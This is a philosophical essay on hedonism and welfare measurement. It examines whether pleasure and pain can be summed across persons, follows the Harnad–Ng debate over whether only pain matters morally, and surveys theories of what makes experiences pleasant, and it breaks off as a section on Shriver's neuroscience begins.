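# Can Pleasure and Pain Be Summed into One Welfare Measure, and Does Only Pain Matter Morally?

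## What would it mean to put pleasure and pain into one welfare measure?

Welfare, or well-being, is how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it. Hedonism about welfare is the theory that only pleasure in itself makes a life better for that person, and only pain in itself makes it worse. On this theory, friendship, knowledge, money and health matter because of the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent. The utilitarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Starting from hedonism, they proposed adding up everyone's pleasure, subtracting everyone's pain, and choosing the act with the highest result. In 2016 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denied that anyone can do this sum across individuals and concluded that only pain matters morally. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended the sum against him. To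 follow their dispute, we need to know what the sum requires beyond addition and subtraction.

### Hedonism and the classical sum

Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, distinguishes hedonism about welfare from two other theories called hedonism. Psychological hedonism explains all intentional action as the pursuit of pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Ethical hedonism holds that pleasure is the sole good and pain the sole evil. On Sumner's reconstruction, the classical utilitarians used hedonism about welfare to reach ethical hedonism: individual welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, welfare is happiness, happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, and so pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end. But someone may agree that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a life goes and still deny that morality should give weight to both.

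"Pleasure" and "pain" have much broader meanings here than in ordinary speech. Pleasure is any experience that feels good, from a warm bath to finding a joke funny, and pain is any experience that feels bad, including grief and boredom as well as toothache. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, admits that it sounds odd to call boredom or a bad taste in the mouth painful, but he finds the alternatives no better. "Displeasure", for example, is comically mild as a word for torture. Many writers use "happiness" and "suffering" for the same two classes of experience.

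Jeremy Bentham set out the counting procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For each person an act affects, we list the pleasures and pains it produces, both at once and later, and give each a value that rises with its intensity and duration. (Bentham also made the value depend on how certain and how near in time the feeling is, though Nelson is unsure whether he meant this to bear on how good a pleasure is in itself.) We then subtract each person's total pain from their total pleasure and add up the resulting balances, counting negative ones as negative. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every moral judgement or law, but he wanted people to keep it in view and thought their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it.

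In modern notation, with P for a person's total pleasure and N for that person's total pain, the classical sum is

$$W = \sum_{i} (P_i - N_i)$$

where i runs over all the individuals and W is the net welfare of the whole population. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, explained the minus sign: a pain balances an equal amount of pleasure, and the two "annihilate each other for purposes of ethical calculation". His sum took in every sentient being, including animals and people not yet born. He was also frank about what it presupposes. Every pleasure and every pain must have a quantity, positive, negative or zero, that one can weigh at least roughly against every other. Without that, he wrote, the attempt to make the sum as great as possible would be "a mathematical absurdity".

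### Five tasks inside one formula

Tom plans a party in the flat above Ines, who has a headache coming on. Suppose someone could foresee how much pleasure and pain each of them would feel that evening, and wrote down these numbers:

| | Party goes ahead | Tom calls it off |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's pleasure | 9 | 2 |
| Tom's pain | 1 | 3 |
| Ines's pleasure | 1 | 4 |
| Ines's pain | 5 | 1 |
| Net welfare | (9 − 1) + (1 − 5) = 4 | (2 − 3) + (4 − 1) = 2 |

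The party should go ahead according to the classical sum. But calculating this sum requires assuming a unit for pleasure, a unit for pain, a zero point, an exchange rate between the two within each person, and a common unit between Tom and Ines.

To add pleasures and pains together, we need numbers that show how strong each feeling is, not just how the feelings rank. If we knew only the ranking, we could change Tom's 9 to a 6 and it would still be the biggest pleasure in the table, but the party would then score only 1 and lose. Changing only Ines's pain from 5 to 8 would also preserve the ranking and lower the party's score to 1.

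A unit also has to let longer duration make up for lower intensity. Ines's 5 might be a headache of intensity 2 that lasts two and a half hours, which counts the same in the sum as a headache of intensity 5 that lasts one hour. Sidgwick thought this followed from the idea that one feeling is more intense than another in some definite ratio, because the weaker feeling, if prolonged enough, must equal the stronger in amount.

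The zero, which Sidgwick called the hedonistic zero, is the point at which an experience feels neither good nor bad. He did not think it mattered whether anyone is ever in exactly that state, so long as we can conceive of a point where feeling passes from good to bad. Suppose Tom and Ines both placed it too low, so that each person's net score for each evening is 3 too high. Correcting the error lowers the party's total from 4 to −2 and the quiet evening's from 2 to −4. The party still scores 2 higher, but both evenings turn out to be bad on balance. If the outcomes contain different people or last for different lengths of time, misplacing the zero can also change the ranking, because an extra hour or person raises the total when the experience is slightly above the true zero and lowers it when it is slightly below.

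Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about where the zero point lies on a scale of pleasure and pain. Epicurus equated freedom from pain with the highest possible pleasure, so his scale has nothing above it. Sidgwick rejected this as contrary to common experience, and thought that a healthy person gets moderate pleasure from just going about the day.

The exchange rate is the number of units of pleasure that just make up for one unit of pain. The table assumes a rate of one. If the rate is λ instead, the party scores 10 − 6λ and the quiet evening scores 6 − 4λ. They tie when λ is 2, and at any higher rate Tom should call off the party. People seem to use rough rates like this when they decide for themselves. Derek Parfit, quoted by the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016), gives the example of putting up with intense cold on a mountain's summit for a sublime view.

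Such a rate could reflect either a fact about the two feelings or a judgement about their worth. Nelson, who defends the hedonist sum for a single life, claims only that all pleasures share one measure and all pains share another. He thinks the common scale has to measure how good the pleasures are for us and how bad the pains are.

All of this could be in order for Tom and for Ines separately and the total could still be meaningless, because his units may not be hers. If one of Ines's units is worth two of Tom's, the party scores 8 − 8 = 0 and the quiet evening −1 + 6 = 5. In fact the verdict flips as soon as the ratio passes nine to seven. With both conversions written in, the formula becomes

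$$W = \sum_{i} k_i (P_i - \lambda_i N_i)$$

where λ is the exchange rate within a person and k turns that person's units into common ones. The classical formula is the special case in which every λ and every k equals 1.

### Which kind of scale the sum requires

How much information a number carries depends on its scale. Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, sets out S. S. Stevens's standard classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since first and second may be a fraction of a second apart while third and fourth are a full minute apart. Any other increasing series of numbers would record the same order.

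An interval scale also has equal steps. On a Celsius thermometer, the step from 33 to 34 degrees equals the step from 43 to 44. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Replacing each number x with mx + b, where m is positive, loses no information.

A ratio scale, such as length in feet, also has a non-arbitrary zero. A two-foot stick is therefore twice as long as a one-foot stick, and the only way to rescale lengths without losing information is to change the unit, which replaces each value x with mx for some positive m. Philosophers and economists call both interval and ratio scales "cardinal".

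The distinction between cardinal and ordinal scales matters whenever a survey asks people to score their happiness out of ten. *A Happy Probability* (2024) explains that if the answers are cardinal, researchers can add and average them as they do weights or incomes. If they are ordinal, a higher number means the person feels better, but by an unknown amount.

Ordinal numbers are not enough for the classical sum, because replacing Tom's 9 with a 6 can keep the order the same but change the answer. If Tom and Ines share a unit, and there is a one-for-one exchange rate, an interval scale can rank outcomes that contain the same people for the same time, because a misplaced zero shifts their totals equally. Anything more requires a ratio scale, including judging whether a total is above or below zero, whether a longer life holds more welfare than a shorter one, or whether a larger population does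 better than a smaller one. Unlike the scales for length and weight, this ratio scale must also run below zero.

Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering have enough structure to fit such a scale, and uses four people to illustrate what it requires. We must be able to say that Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, and then add the values to get −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Doubling every number to get −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 would work just as well, since the ratios stay the same. A rough estimate such as "roughly ten times as much" is good enough, provided there is a real quantity to estimate.

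### Three meanings of "incommensurable"

Critics of summing pleasure and pain often object that the two are incommensurable. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. In moral philosophy, the term has become a label for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Three of its meanings bear on pleasure and pain, and it is easy to argue for one and then draw a conclusion that depends on another.

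Chang reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that lack a shared unit. For example, we cannot say that the fairness of a progressive tax is three times as valuable as the pleasure of eating blueberry pie. We may still be able to rank such values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone for whom oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, although we cannot say how much better. Likewise, the pain of a badly burnt hand may clearly exceed the pleasure of a biscuit, even if we cannot put a number on the difference.

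Other writers use the word for things that have no ranking, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. Yet if they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, and it does not seem to. Something similar could be said of a week of hard climbing, full of elation and misery, and a placid week at home. A slightly better lunch on the mountain does not settle which week went better. Raz calls such things incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang argues that some of them can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Other philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better" or to our ignorance.

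The remaining meaning is that no amount of one thing makes up for the other. In Chang's example of the strict version, no quantity of chocolate could be worth as much as the use of even a little finger. On a looser version, which James Griffin called discontinuity, enough chocolate might outweigh a small loss of movement, but no amount would outweigh a loss beyond a certain point. Applied to feelings, the looser version might allow pleasant afternoons to make up for a headache but never for a month of torture. Chang also describes a weaker idea, that a loss can remain uncompensated even when one has chosen rightly. A person who takes a thrilling job in a distant city may have made the better choice and still have lost the company of friends, with nothing to replace it.

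The oatmeal case shows that two things can be ranked even if they share no unit. Anyone who holds that no amount of chocolate outweighs the loss of a finger is ranking the two, so they cannot also claim that no ranking exists. If a given pleasure and a given pain really had no ranking, neither would outrank the other. A pain that no pleasure can compensate for may also still be measurable, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one thing can outrank any amount of another while both have precise values. Sidgwick was untroubled by the thought that the smallest amount of some pleasures might outweigh the greatest amount of others. He said that anyone doing the sum could then treat the lesser kind as practically non-existent.

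### Defenders and critics

Bentham and Sidgwick are the classical defenders of summing pleasure and pain. Sumner reads John Stuart Mill as sharing the essentials of their theory of welfare, but Mill also wrote that "pain is always heterogeneous with pleasure", and left the comparison to people who had felt both. Among later writers, Ng holds an especially strong version of the view. He defines a person's net happiness over a period as good feelings minus bad ones, each weighted by intensity and duration, and says this is in principle fully measurable and comparable between people.

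Critics object to different items on the list. Knutsson reports that some think happiness and suffering are too different to measure on one scale, even if each can be measured on its own. If so, there is no factual exchange rate between them to find. Many economists reject either cardinal measurement of utility, their usual term for satisfaction or preference, or comparisons of it between people. John Rawls's objection from the separateness of persons would hold even if all five tasks were easy, because he denies that one person's benefit can compensate another for hardship. Harnad objects to using a common unit across individuals.

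## How does the argument from incommensurability to "only pain matters" run?

The dispute between Ng and Harnad began with farmed animals. In 2016 Ng argued in *Animal Sentience*, a journal Harnad had founded, that simple, common-sense measures could spare animals enormous suffering at little cost to humans, or even at a saving. His proposals included larger cages for factory chickens and a ban on cutting live eels.

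The article drew seventeen commentaries. Several commentators complained that Ng put human interests above those of animals, or that he asked for far too little. In "My orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony", Harnad objected to Ng's measure of welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. Ng replied in *Utilitarianism generalized to include animals* (2016). Both men wanted less animal suffering, but they disagreed about whether anyone's enjoyment belongs in the same calculation as suffering.

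### The argument in five steps

Harnad put his position into an abstract of four sentences. Together with the passages that Ng quotes from the commentary, it gives this argument:

1. I can weigh my own pain against my own pleasure.
2. Nobody else can do that weighing for me.
3. No formula can set some people's pleasure against other people's pain.
4. Pleasure matters morally only where lacking it is painful.
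5. So to maximise welfare is to minimise pain.

As an example of weighing his own feelings, Harnad describes deciding how many lashes he would endure for how many orgasms. Ng concluded from this example that Harnad meant pain and pleasure are incommensurable only between individuals. The abstract also says without qualification that they are "incommensurable", which could mean that nobody can compare them even in their own case. Ng thought that reading contrary to common sense, since even a mouse will cross a strip that gives painful shocks to get electrical stimulation of the pleasure centre in its brain.

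Harnad denies that others can weigh his pleasures against his pains for him, because nobody else can judge the trade and because he doubts that any two people would agree on their exchange rates. Suppose Ann would take four lashes for an orgasm and Ben would take only one. The general formula for net welfare allows for this difference by giving each person their own exchange rate, λ. Ben cannot find Ann's rate by examining his own feelings, but she can tell him. He can then use her rate when he chooses for her, much as he might order her a dish he dislikes because he knows she loves it.

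So neither private knowledge nor disagreement about rates is enough to rule out the sum. Harnad needs the stronger claim that nothing converts Ann's units and Ben's into common ones, which would leave the formula with λs but no ks. Ng replies that comparisons between people are possible in principle, though difficult in practice.

Harnad would include pleasure in the calculation only "to the extent that being deprived of pleasure may sometimes be painful". If a child cries because her father drives past an ice-cream van, her pain at missing the ice cream counts. Her brother, who is asleep and never learns of the van, misses the same pleasure, but on Harnad's view his loss has no moral importance.

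Harnad's abstract also uses "welfare" inconsistently. At the start, he says that he can calculate his own welfare as pleasure minus pain. At the end, he treats maximising welfare as the same thing as minimising pain. These cannot both be true of one quantity. If Ann goes for a cold swim alone and gets 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, her welfare rises by 6, counting one unit of pleasure as offsetting one unit of pain, but she would have had less pain if she had stayed on the beach.

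Harnad's natural reply is that "welfare" in the conclusion means whatever morality tells us to promote, and that Ann may still swim for reasons of her own. He then needs a reason to leave her pleasure out of moral welfare after counting it in her personal welfare. The difficulty of comparing different people cannot be that reason, because Ann is the only person on the beach.

### Testing the argument on Ann and Ben

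In outcome X, Ann has 8 units of pleasure and Ben has 3 units of pain. In outcome Y, neither feels any pleasure or pain. If maximising welfare means minimising pain, Y is better. We can set aside the claim that pleasure matters only where lacking it hurts, and see whether the rest of the argument is enough to show that Y is better.

At an exchange rate of r units of Ann's pleasure to one unit of Ben's pain, X is worth 8 − 3r and Y is worth 0, so X is better whenever r is below 8/3. At one for one, X is better by 5, and at three for one, it is worse by 1. Whether a classical utilitarian sides with Ann therefore depends on the rate.

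Suppose Harnad is right that there is no such rate. If this means only that the two feelings share no unit, someone might still rank X and Y by rough judgement, as one can rank two breakfasts without scoring them. If it means that Ann's pleasure and Ben's pain can't be ranked at all, then neither X nor Y is better. They aren't equally good either, because then raising Ann's pleasure from 8 to 9 would make X better, and it doesn't. The lack of a ranking would therefore give someone choosing between them no reason to spare Ben.

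This failure to rank is also symmetrical. Ann's gain cannot make up for the 3 units of pain Ben suffers in a move from Y to X, and Ben's relief cannot make up for the 8 units of pleasure Ann loses in a move from X to Y. The impossibility of trading pleasure against pain seems to favour Ben only if we picture Y as the starting point and X as something Ann does to him.

We can still rank some outcomes without an exchange rate. Suppose that in a third outcome, Z, Ben again has 3 units of pain but Ann has only 2 units of pleasure. Anyone who thinks both feelings matter will prefer X to Z, because Ann is better off in X and Ben is no worse off. But if maximising welfare is the same as minimising pain, X and Z are equally good. So a person could accept everything Harnad says about trade-offs between people, but still value pleasure and reject his conclusion.

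If "incommensurable" means instead that no amount of pleasure makes up for a given pain, Y is better than X, but the argument's premise then already contains most of its conclusion. On the other meanings, the argument needs a further premise.

### Premises that would make Y better

One candidate is that pleasure has no moral value. Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, calls the resulting theory absolute negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about the outcome with the least suffering, and in the absolute version only suffering counts. On this view, Y is better than X because Ben's pain is the only morally relevant feeling in either outcome.

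The conclusion does follow from this premise, but it no longer depends on incommensurability. If a perfect meter measured Ann's pleasure and Ben's pain in the same unit, at 8 and 3, Harnad's claim about formulas would be false. Y would still be better, because Ann's 8 would have a weight of zero. Harnad's fourth step, that pleasure matters only where lacking it hurts, amounts to the same premise.

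Another candidate is that pain has absolute priority over pleasure. In this version, which Ord calls lexical, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the smallest suffering. Y is better than X, as before. X is also better than Z, because Ben's pain is the same in both and Ann's pleasure breaks the tie.

Incommensurability might have a modest role here, since people who cannot find an exchange rate between pleasure and pain need some other way to choose. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering rejects the idea that extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness. It treats the two as incomparable, but also argues that preventing suffering has "morally dominant priority". That priority is a separate moral judgement, since someone could agree that the two experiences are incomparable and give priority to happiness, or to neither.

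Or the missing premise might be that it is wrong to impose pain on some people for the pleasure of others. Many people would object for this reason to causing one person agony to give others orgasms, whatever they think about measurement. Under this premise, Ann must not hurt Ben even if that is the only way to get her 8 units. But this is a rule about how to act, and it doesn't settle whether X is a worse state of affairs than Y.

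A rule against hurting people for pleasure differs from the aim of minimising pain in cases where nobody has hurt anyone. Suppose that Ben's pain comes from a toothache, and that Ann, the only dentist in the village, would have to leave a wonderful party to treat him. She has not imposed the toothache on Ben for the sake of her party, so the rule does not apply. If her only aim were to minimise pain, she would have to go. The rule and the aim also differ when hurting Ben would spare five strangers the same amount of pain each. Minimising pain would require Ann to hurt him. The rule against hurting people for pleasure would not apply, and a broader rule against using people would forbid hurting him.

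Ord makes a similar point about utopias that can be built only by forcing innocent people to suffer. Most of us find something abhorrent in building one. Ord thinks it would still seem wrong if the utopia contained less suffering overall than the alternative, and a wish to minimise suffering cannot explain that reaction. He attributes it to the connection between the victims' suffering and the joys they were forced to suffer for.

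| View | X or Y? | X or Z? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain trade one for one | X is better (5 against 0) | X is better (5 against −1) |
| Both matter, but have no ranking | Neither is better | X is better |
| Pleasure has no moral value | Y is better | Equally good |
| Pain has absolute priority | Y is better | X is better |
| It is wrong to impose pain for others' pleasure | No ranking, but nobody may hurt Ben to bring about X | No ranking |

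A related argument about animal experiments has the same gap. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare*, Adam Shriver (2014) draws on neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. He also cites the general finding that bad experiences are stronger than good ones. He concludes that preventing more suffering might justify an experiment that causes suffering, but that an increase in happiness alone never could. However, a difference in type does not settle how pleasure and pain rank, and the greater strength of bad experiences would most naturally support a high exchange rate between them. The conclusion that happiness alone could "never" justify the experiment requires something like absolute priority for preventing suffering, or a rule about what experimenters may do to animals.

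### Which premise Harnad holds

Harnad's statements in the exchange fit the view that pleasure has no moral value. He says "only pain matters morally", and he counts pleasure only where its absence hurts. Giving pain absolute priority would still let pleasure break ties, but Harnad rules that out, since he regards a world of "pleasure zombies", who feel pleasure but no pain, as morally irrelevant.

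Harnad's reasons for caring about animals often look more like a rule of action than a goal of minimising pain. In a later essay, *Animal Suffering*, he condemns the suffering that humans inflict on animals needlessly, for food, fur and fun. Where life or health is at stake, he thinks every member of every species can and should protect its own vital interests. Whether it is permissible to hurt another creature therefore depends on necessity. A hiker may fight off a bear without first estimating whether the bear will suffer more than he would. If he had to minimise pain, whether he could fight back would depend on that estimate.

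In the same essay, Harnad complains that utilitarianism appeals to the head, or to a computer, when it should appeal to the heart. This is odd from someone who wants to minimise a quantity. It makes more sense if he mainly objects to people clinging to their own pleasures while animals suffer for them, which is the point he makes there by contrasting orgasms with agony.

Some of his other remarks don't fully fit either premise. Harnad (2022), in *Dale Jamieson on sentience and "agency"*, writes that only sentience, the capacity to feel, is needed for moral consideration. A creature that felt only pleasure would meet that condition. He also seems to assume that whatever is sentient can suffer, which would make this remark consistent with "only pain matters" for real animals, but not for his pleasure zombies.

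A fairer reading is that Harnad makes two separate objections to the classical sum. In the abstract, he joins the claims that pain and pleasure are incommensurable and that only pain matters morally with "and", not "therefore". Ng, who had the full commentary, also took it to raise two kinds of doubt, about whether utilitarianism is practicable and about its moral basis, and he answered them separately. On this reading, Harnad doesn't make an invalid inference from the measurement claim to the moral one. But the measurement claim doesn't support the moral one either, because accepting only that nobody can do the sum gives no reason to stop valuing pleasure.

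Harnad's moral claim still requires him to compare people. If we change Y so that Ann misses her pleasure badly and feels 4 units of pain at the loss, then X, with Ben's 3 units of pain, contains less pain than Y and is better by Harnad's own standard. That verdict requires comparing Ann's pain with Ben's. If several people suffer in each outcome, we also have to add their pains together. Richard Ryder, whose theory of painism also treats pain as the only evil, denies that anyone can do that.

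Ng rejects the pain-only view as a theory of value but accepts something close to it in practice. In everyday life, business and law, he is willing to give more weight to avoiding pain than to increasing pleasure. He reasons that relieving pain probably does more for future welfare, because suffering tends to harm us later and hurting others leads to conflict. He thinks the importance of this practical rule has misled many people, including accomplished moral philosophers, into believing that pain matters more for its own sake.

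### Popper's earlier remark

Some seventy years before Harnad, the philosopher of science Karl Popper both objected to measuring pleasure and pain on one scale and gave pain moral priority. In notes to the first volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), quoted by Ord, he wrote that utilitarians assume "a continuous pleasure-pain scale" on which degrees of pain are negative degrees of pleasure. Sidgwick had made this assumption, so that whatever he said about pleasure would also apply, with the obvious changes, to pain. Popper held that, morally, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and "especially" not when the pain is one person's and the pleasure someone else's. He asked for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness.

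The word "especially" makes Popper's claim broader than Harnad's. Harnad allows each of us to accept lashes for orgasms, whereas Popper, taken literally, denies that the pleasure could morally outweigh the pain even for one person. Popper did not present this as the conclusion of an argument. In a passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces, he says that the lack of symmetry between suffering and happiness is not a matter for "rational argument". He bases it instead on the claim that suffering calls directly for help, while nothing similar calls on us to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.

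Popper intended the principle for politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he began the book in New Zealand around the start of the Second World War and called it part of his "war effort" against totalitarian ideas. He feared that rulers could use the greatest happiness principle as an excuse for benevolent dictatorship. In a passage quoted in NPTEL's *Module 6*, an online lecture on utilitarianism, he proposes that governments should fight avoidable misery and leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. A government that aims to reduce misery can make limited reforms and correct them as it goes, while one that promises a perfect society can use that promise to excuse any hardship it causes.

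The name "negative utilitarianism" came from a critic, R. N. Smart, who objected in 1958 that the principle would favour destroying the world. According to Ord, Popper supposed that this would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but he meant minimising suffering only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, agreed that charity should stop us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense. Others have tried to build a full moral theory from Popper's idea. *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none of them a satisfactory basis for a theory of benevolence.

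Ord also doubts that Popper's contrast between a suffering person and someone who is doing well shows that pain matters more than pleasure. The suffering person is worse off, and helping them means removing pain instead of adding happiness, so either difference could explain why their claim seems stronger. To separate the two, Ord asks us to choose between sparing a very fortunate, happy person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose to give the happiness, or who hesitates, cares at least partly about who is worse off.

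The same doubt applies to Harnad's title, since we naturally assume the person having the orgasms is better off than the one in agony. It also applies to Ann and Ben. If Ann's 8 units of pleasure are the one good evening in a miserable year, and Ben's 3 units of pain are a stubbed toe on his honeymoon, it is much harder to believe Y is the better outcome.

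## Are pleasure and pain opposite ends of one quantity?

Harnad accepted weighing his own pleasures against his own pains and doubted only sums across people. An older objection applies even to sums within one person. Sunbathing, winning a tense match and learning that your child is happy are all pleasures in the broad sense, but they don't seem to feel alike. Grief, a bee sting and boredom seem just as different from one another. If someone scores the sunbathing at 4 and the grief at −9, it is fair to ask what quantity those numbers measure.

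*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (Moen, 2012) sets out the heterogeneity objection in two steps. The first is that pleasures share no quality that makes them pleasures, and pains share none that makes them pains. The second is that, without such a quality, nobody can rank them by how much of it they contain. The philosopher Rem Edwards accepted the first step and held that pleasures have only a family resemblance, in which each is like some others but no single feature is common to all. Even among bodily pains, throbbing, stabbing and shooting pains differ in kind, not amount.

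Yet we rank pleasures and pains all the time, and one sometimes seems to change gradually into the other. In Moen's example, the first four slices of bread are pleasant, the next two are neutral, and forcing down more after the seventh is painful. He thinks we must accept both that pleasures and pains are varied and that we can rank them, and he examines three theories that try to account for both.

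### Wanting the feeling

Response theories look for the common element in how we react to our feelings. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) defends a version on which a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, to be having it. "For its own sake" excludes the sting of rubbing alcohol on a cut, which someone might welcome only as a sign that the alcohol is working. An unpleasant sensation is one that the person wants not to be having.

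If pleasures are feelings we want to occur and pains are feelings we want not to occur, the strength of the desire can measure both on one scale, with indifference at zero. The two desires are the same attitude aimed at opposite outcomes. This also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, which Heathwood thinks is a mystery if they are simply two felt qualities. Felt qualities can differ without being opposites, as the sounds of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo do.

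The main objection is that the theory gets the explanation backwards. We want pancakes because they taste good. Moen points out that if their tasting good consists in our wanting the taste, this explanation becomes "I want it because I want it". Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, offers response theorists a reply, though he rejects their view. Someone who tastes quinine immediately wants to spit it out, and the unpleasantness might consist in that first urge. The first urge can then explain later ones, such as wanting a glass of water. This reply preserves some of our ordinary explanations, but the unpleasantness still can't explain the first urge, which is what the objection was about.

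A scale based on desire must also give the right amounts of pleasure and pain, and Rachels doubts that the strength of our urges does. Being tickled can produce a frantic urge to make it stop, yet be hardly unpleasant. A massage can be intensely pleasant and leave us too relaxed to do much about prolonging it. Some people with depression have little impulse to change their condition, so their misery would count as mild on this scale. A response theorist can reply that something else strengthens the urge in the tickling case and masks it in the other two.

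Heathwood can give a better answer, because by "desire" he means only favouring something, not being moved to act. A depressed person who stays in bed may still be wholly against feeling this way. But if we can no longer judge the strength of this attitude from behaviour, we have to rely on introspection, and desire is then no easier to measure than the feeling it was meant to replace.

Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, ask whether wanting an experience has a feel of its own. Suppose it doesn't, and Amy has a wonderful day at an amusement park while her twin has exactly the same conscious experience but the opposite attitudes. The theory then implies that the twin's day was miserable, although it felt just like Amy's. If wanting always does have a feel, every pleasure must involve that feel, and the heterogeneity objection applies again. Defenders of response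 theories sometimes point out that some people love beer and others hate it, even though it may taste the same to both. Pallies and Dietz reply that those who hate it probably also feel disgust, so their whole experience differs.

According to the compromise theory in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, pleasures are experiences that dispose us to want them because of how they feel. Pleasures can therefore feel very different from each other and still all have this effect on us.

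### A gauge in the mind

Split experience theory, which Moen attributes to Bentham, holds that each pleasure or pain has two parts. One is a sensation with its own character, such as the taste of wine or the pressure of a headache. The other is an accompanying feeling of goodness or badness that varies only in amount. Moen compares this feeling to the reading on an inner gauge, which would place massages, music and toothache on one scale, as a thermometer does with sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes.

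The gauge theory also accounts for changes in what people like. Children usually dislike coffee, and many grow up to like it, although it seems to taste much the same. On this theory, the same taste now affects the gauge differently.

But pleasures and pains don't seem to come in two parts. Rachels observes that when you jam a finger, you notice just one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there and a general drop in how you feel. William Alston argued that a separate feeling of pleasure should distract us from what we are enjoying, but the more we enjoy an activity, the more it usually absorbs us.

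Moen suggests eating some chocolate while pinching your finger. If both feelings are mild, you may feel pleasure in one place and pain in another at the same time, and a gauge with one reading could not register both. Bentham's defenders could posit several gauges, or one gauge with several readings, but the theory would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Moen grants that a single gauge fits pleasures better than pains, since a pleasure often seems to be felt throughout us rather than in one place.

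Suppose that in the chocolate test, the chocolate gives 3 units of pleasure and the pinch gives 3 units of pain. If they count equally, total welfare is 0, the same as for a minute spent looking at a blank wall. But if it takes two units of pleasure to make up for one unit of pain, the chocolate and pinch come to 3 − 6 = −3, while the wall is still at 0. Anyone who thinks pain should weigh more than pleasure therefore needs both amounts, and a single reading for each moment doesn't record them.

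### Loudness without a loud sound

Moen defends dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. He develops Shelly Kagan's analogy with loudness. A symphony, rain and a chirping bird sound nothing alike, but we can still say which is loudest. Loudness is a respect in which all sounds vary, not an extra sound or our reaction to what we hear. Pleasantness would likewise be a respect in which tastes, moods and thoughts vary, so it would be a mistake to look for it as a separate sensation.

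Treating pleasantness as a dimension of experience, as volume is a dimension of sound, avoids most of the problems with the gauge. The pain is in the jammed finger because the sensation there is itself unpleasant. Enjoyment doesn't distract us from music any more than volume does. We can taste chocolate and feel a pinch at the same time, just as we can hear a shout and a whisper together. A taste can become pleasant over the years, just as a tune can be played more loudly. And because a dimension allows for more and less, every pleasure and pain has a place in a single order.

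But loudness runs in only one direction, up from silence, whereas pleasure and pain are supposed to run in opposite directions from a zero in the middle. The analogy therefore explains how very different experiences can share a magnitude, but not how two of them can be opposites. It fits equally well with a rival view that pleasantness and unpleasantness are two separate dimensions, each starting from nothing. The bread example is compatible with both views, because one dimension could fade out before the other begins. Moen sees part of the difficulty and doesn't claim that all experiences have a place on the scale, since it is unclear how an experience at the zero point would differ from one that isn't on the scale.

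David Sobel, another critic of the theory, argues in *Pleasure as a Mental State* (2009) that Kagan has found no coherent position between treating pleasure as a special sensation and explaining it by desire. Rachels agrees with Moen that unpleasantness belongs to the experience itself, but thinks unpleasant experiences are too varied to have a common feel. He suggests that what unites them is that they are bad because of how they feel. On that proposal, a scale covering all of them would measure how bad they are, and there might be no underlying amount of feeling corresponding to that badness.

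Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, argues that philosophers have too quickly dismissed the idea that pleasures share a quality, and that neither introspection nor science gives clear evidence against it. This seems right about introspection. Someone who finds no common ingredient in enjoying a sunny afternoon and winning a match has evidence against the view that pleasure is a separate ingredient of experiences, but much less against the view that it is a dimension along which they vary.

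The analogy answers the heterogeneity objection as it stands, because variety alone doesn't rule out a common magnitude, but dimensionalism seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from it. The analogy also doesn't supply the units that the classical sum needs, because "more and less" gives only an order. Those units would have to come from somewhere else, such as the trade-offs people are willing to make.

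### Shriver's case for two kinds of experience

Shriver thinks neuroscience can answer questions about pleasure and pain that introspection cannot, and he tests three ways in which the two might be symmetrical. The Epicurean view is that pleasure is just the absence of pain. Bentham's arithmetic suggests that a unit of pleasure raises well-being as much as a unit of pain lowers it. Sidgwick's view is that pain relates to well-being in the same way pleasure does, but with the opposite sign.

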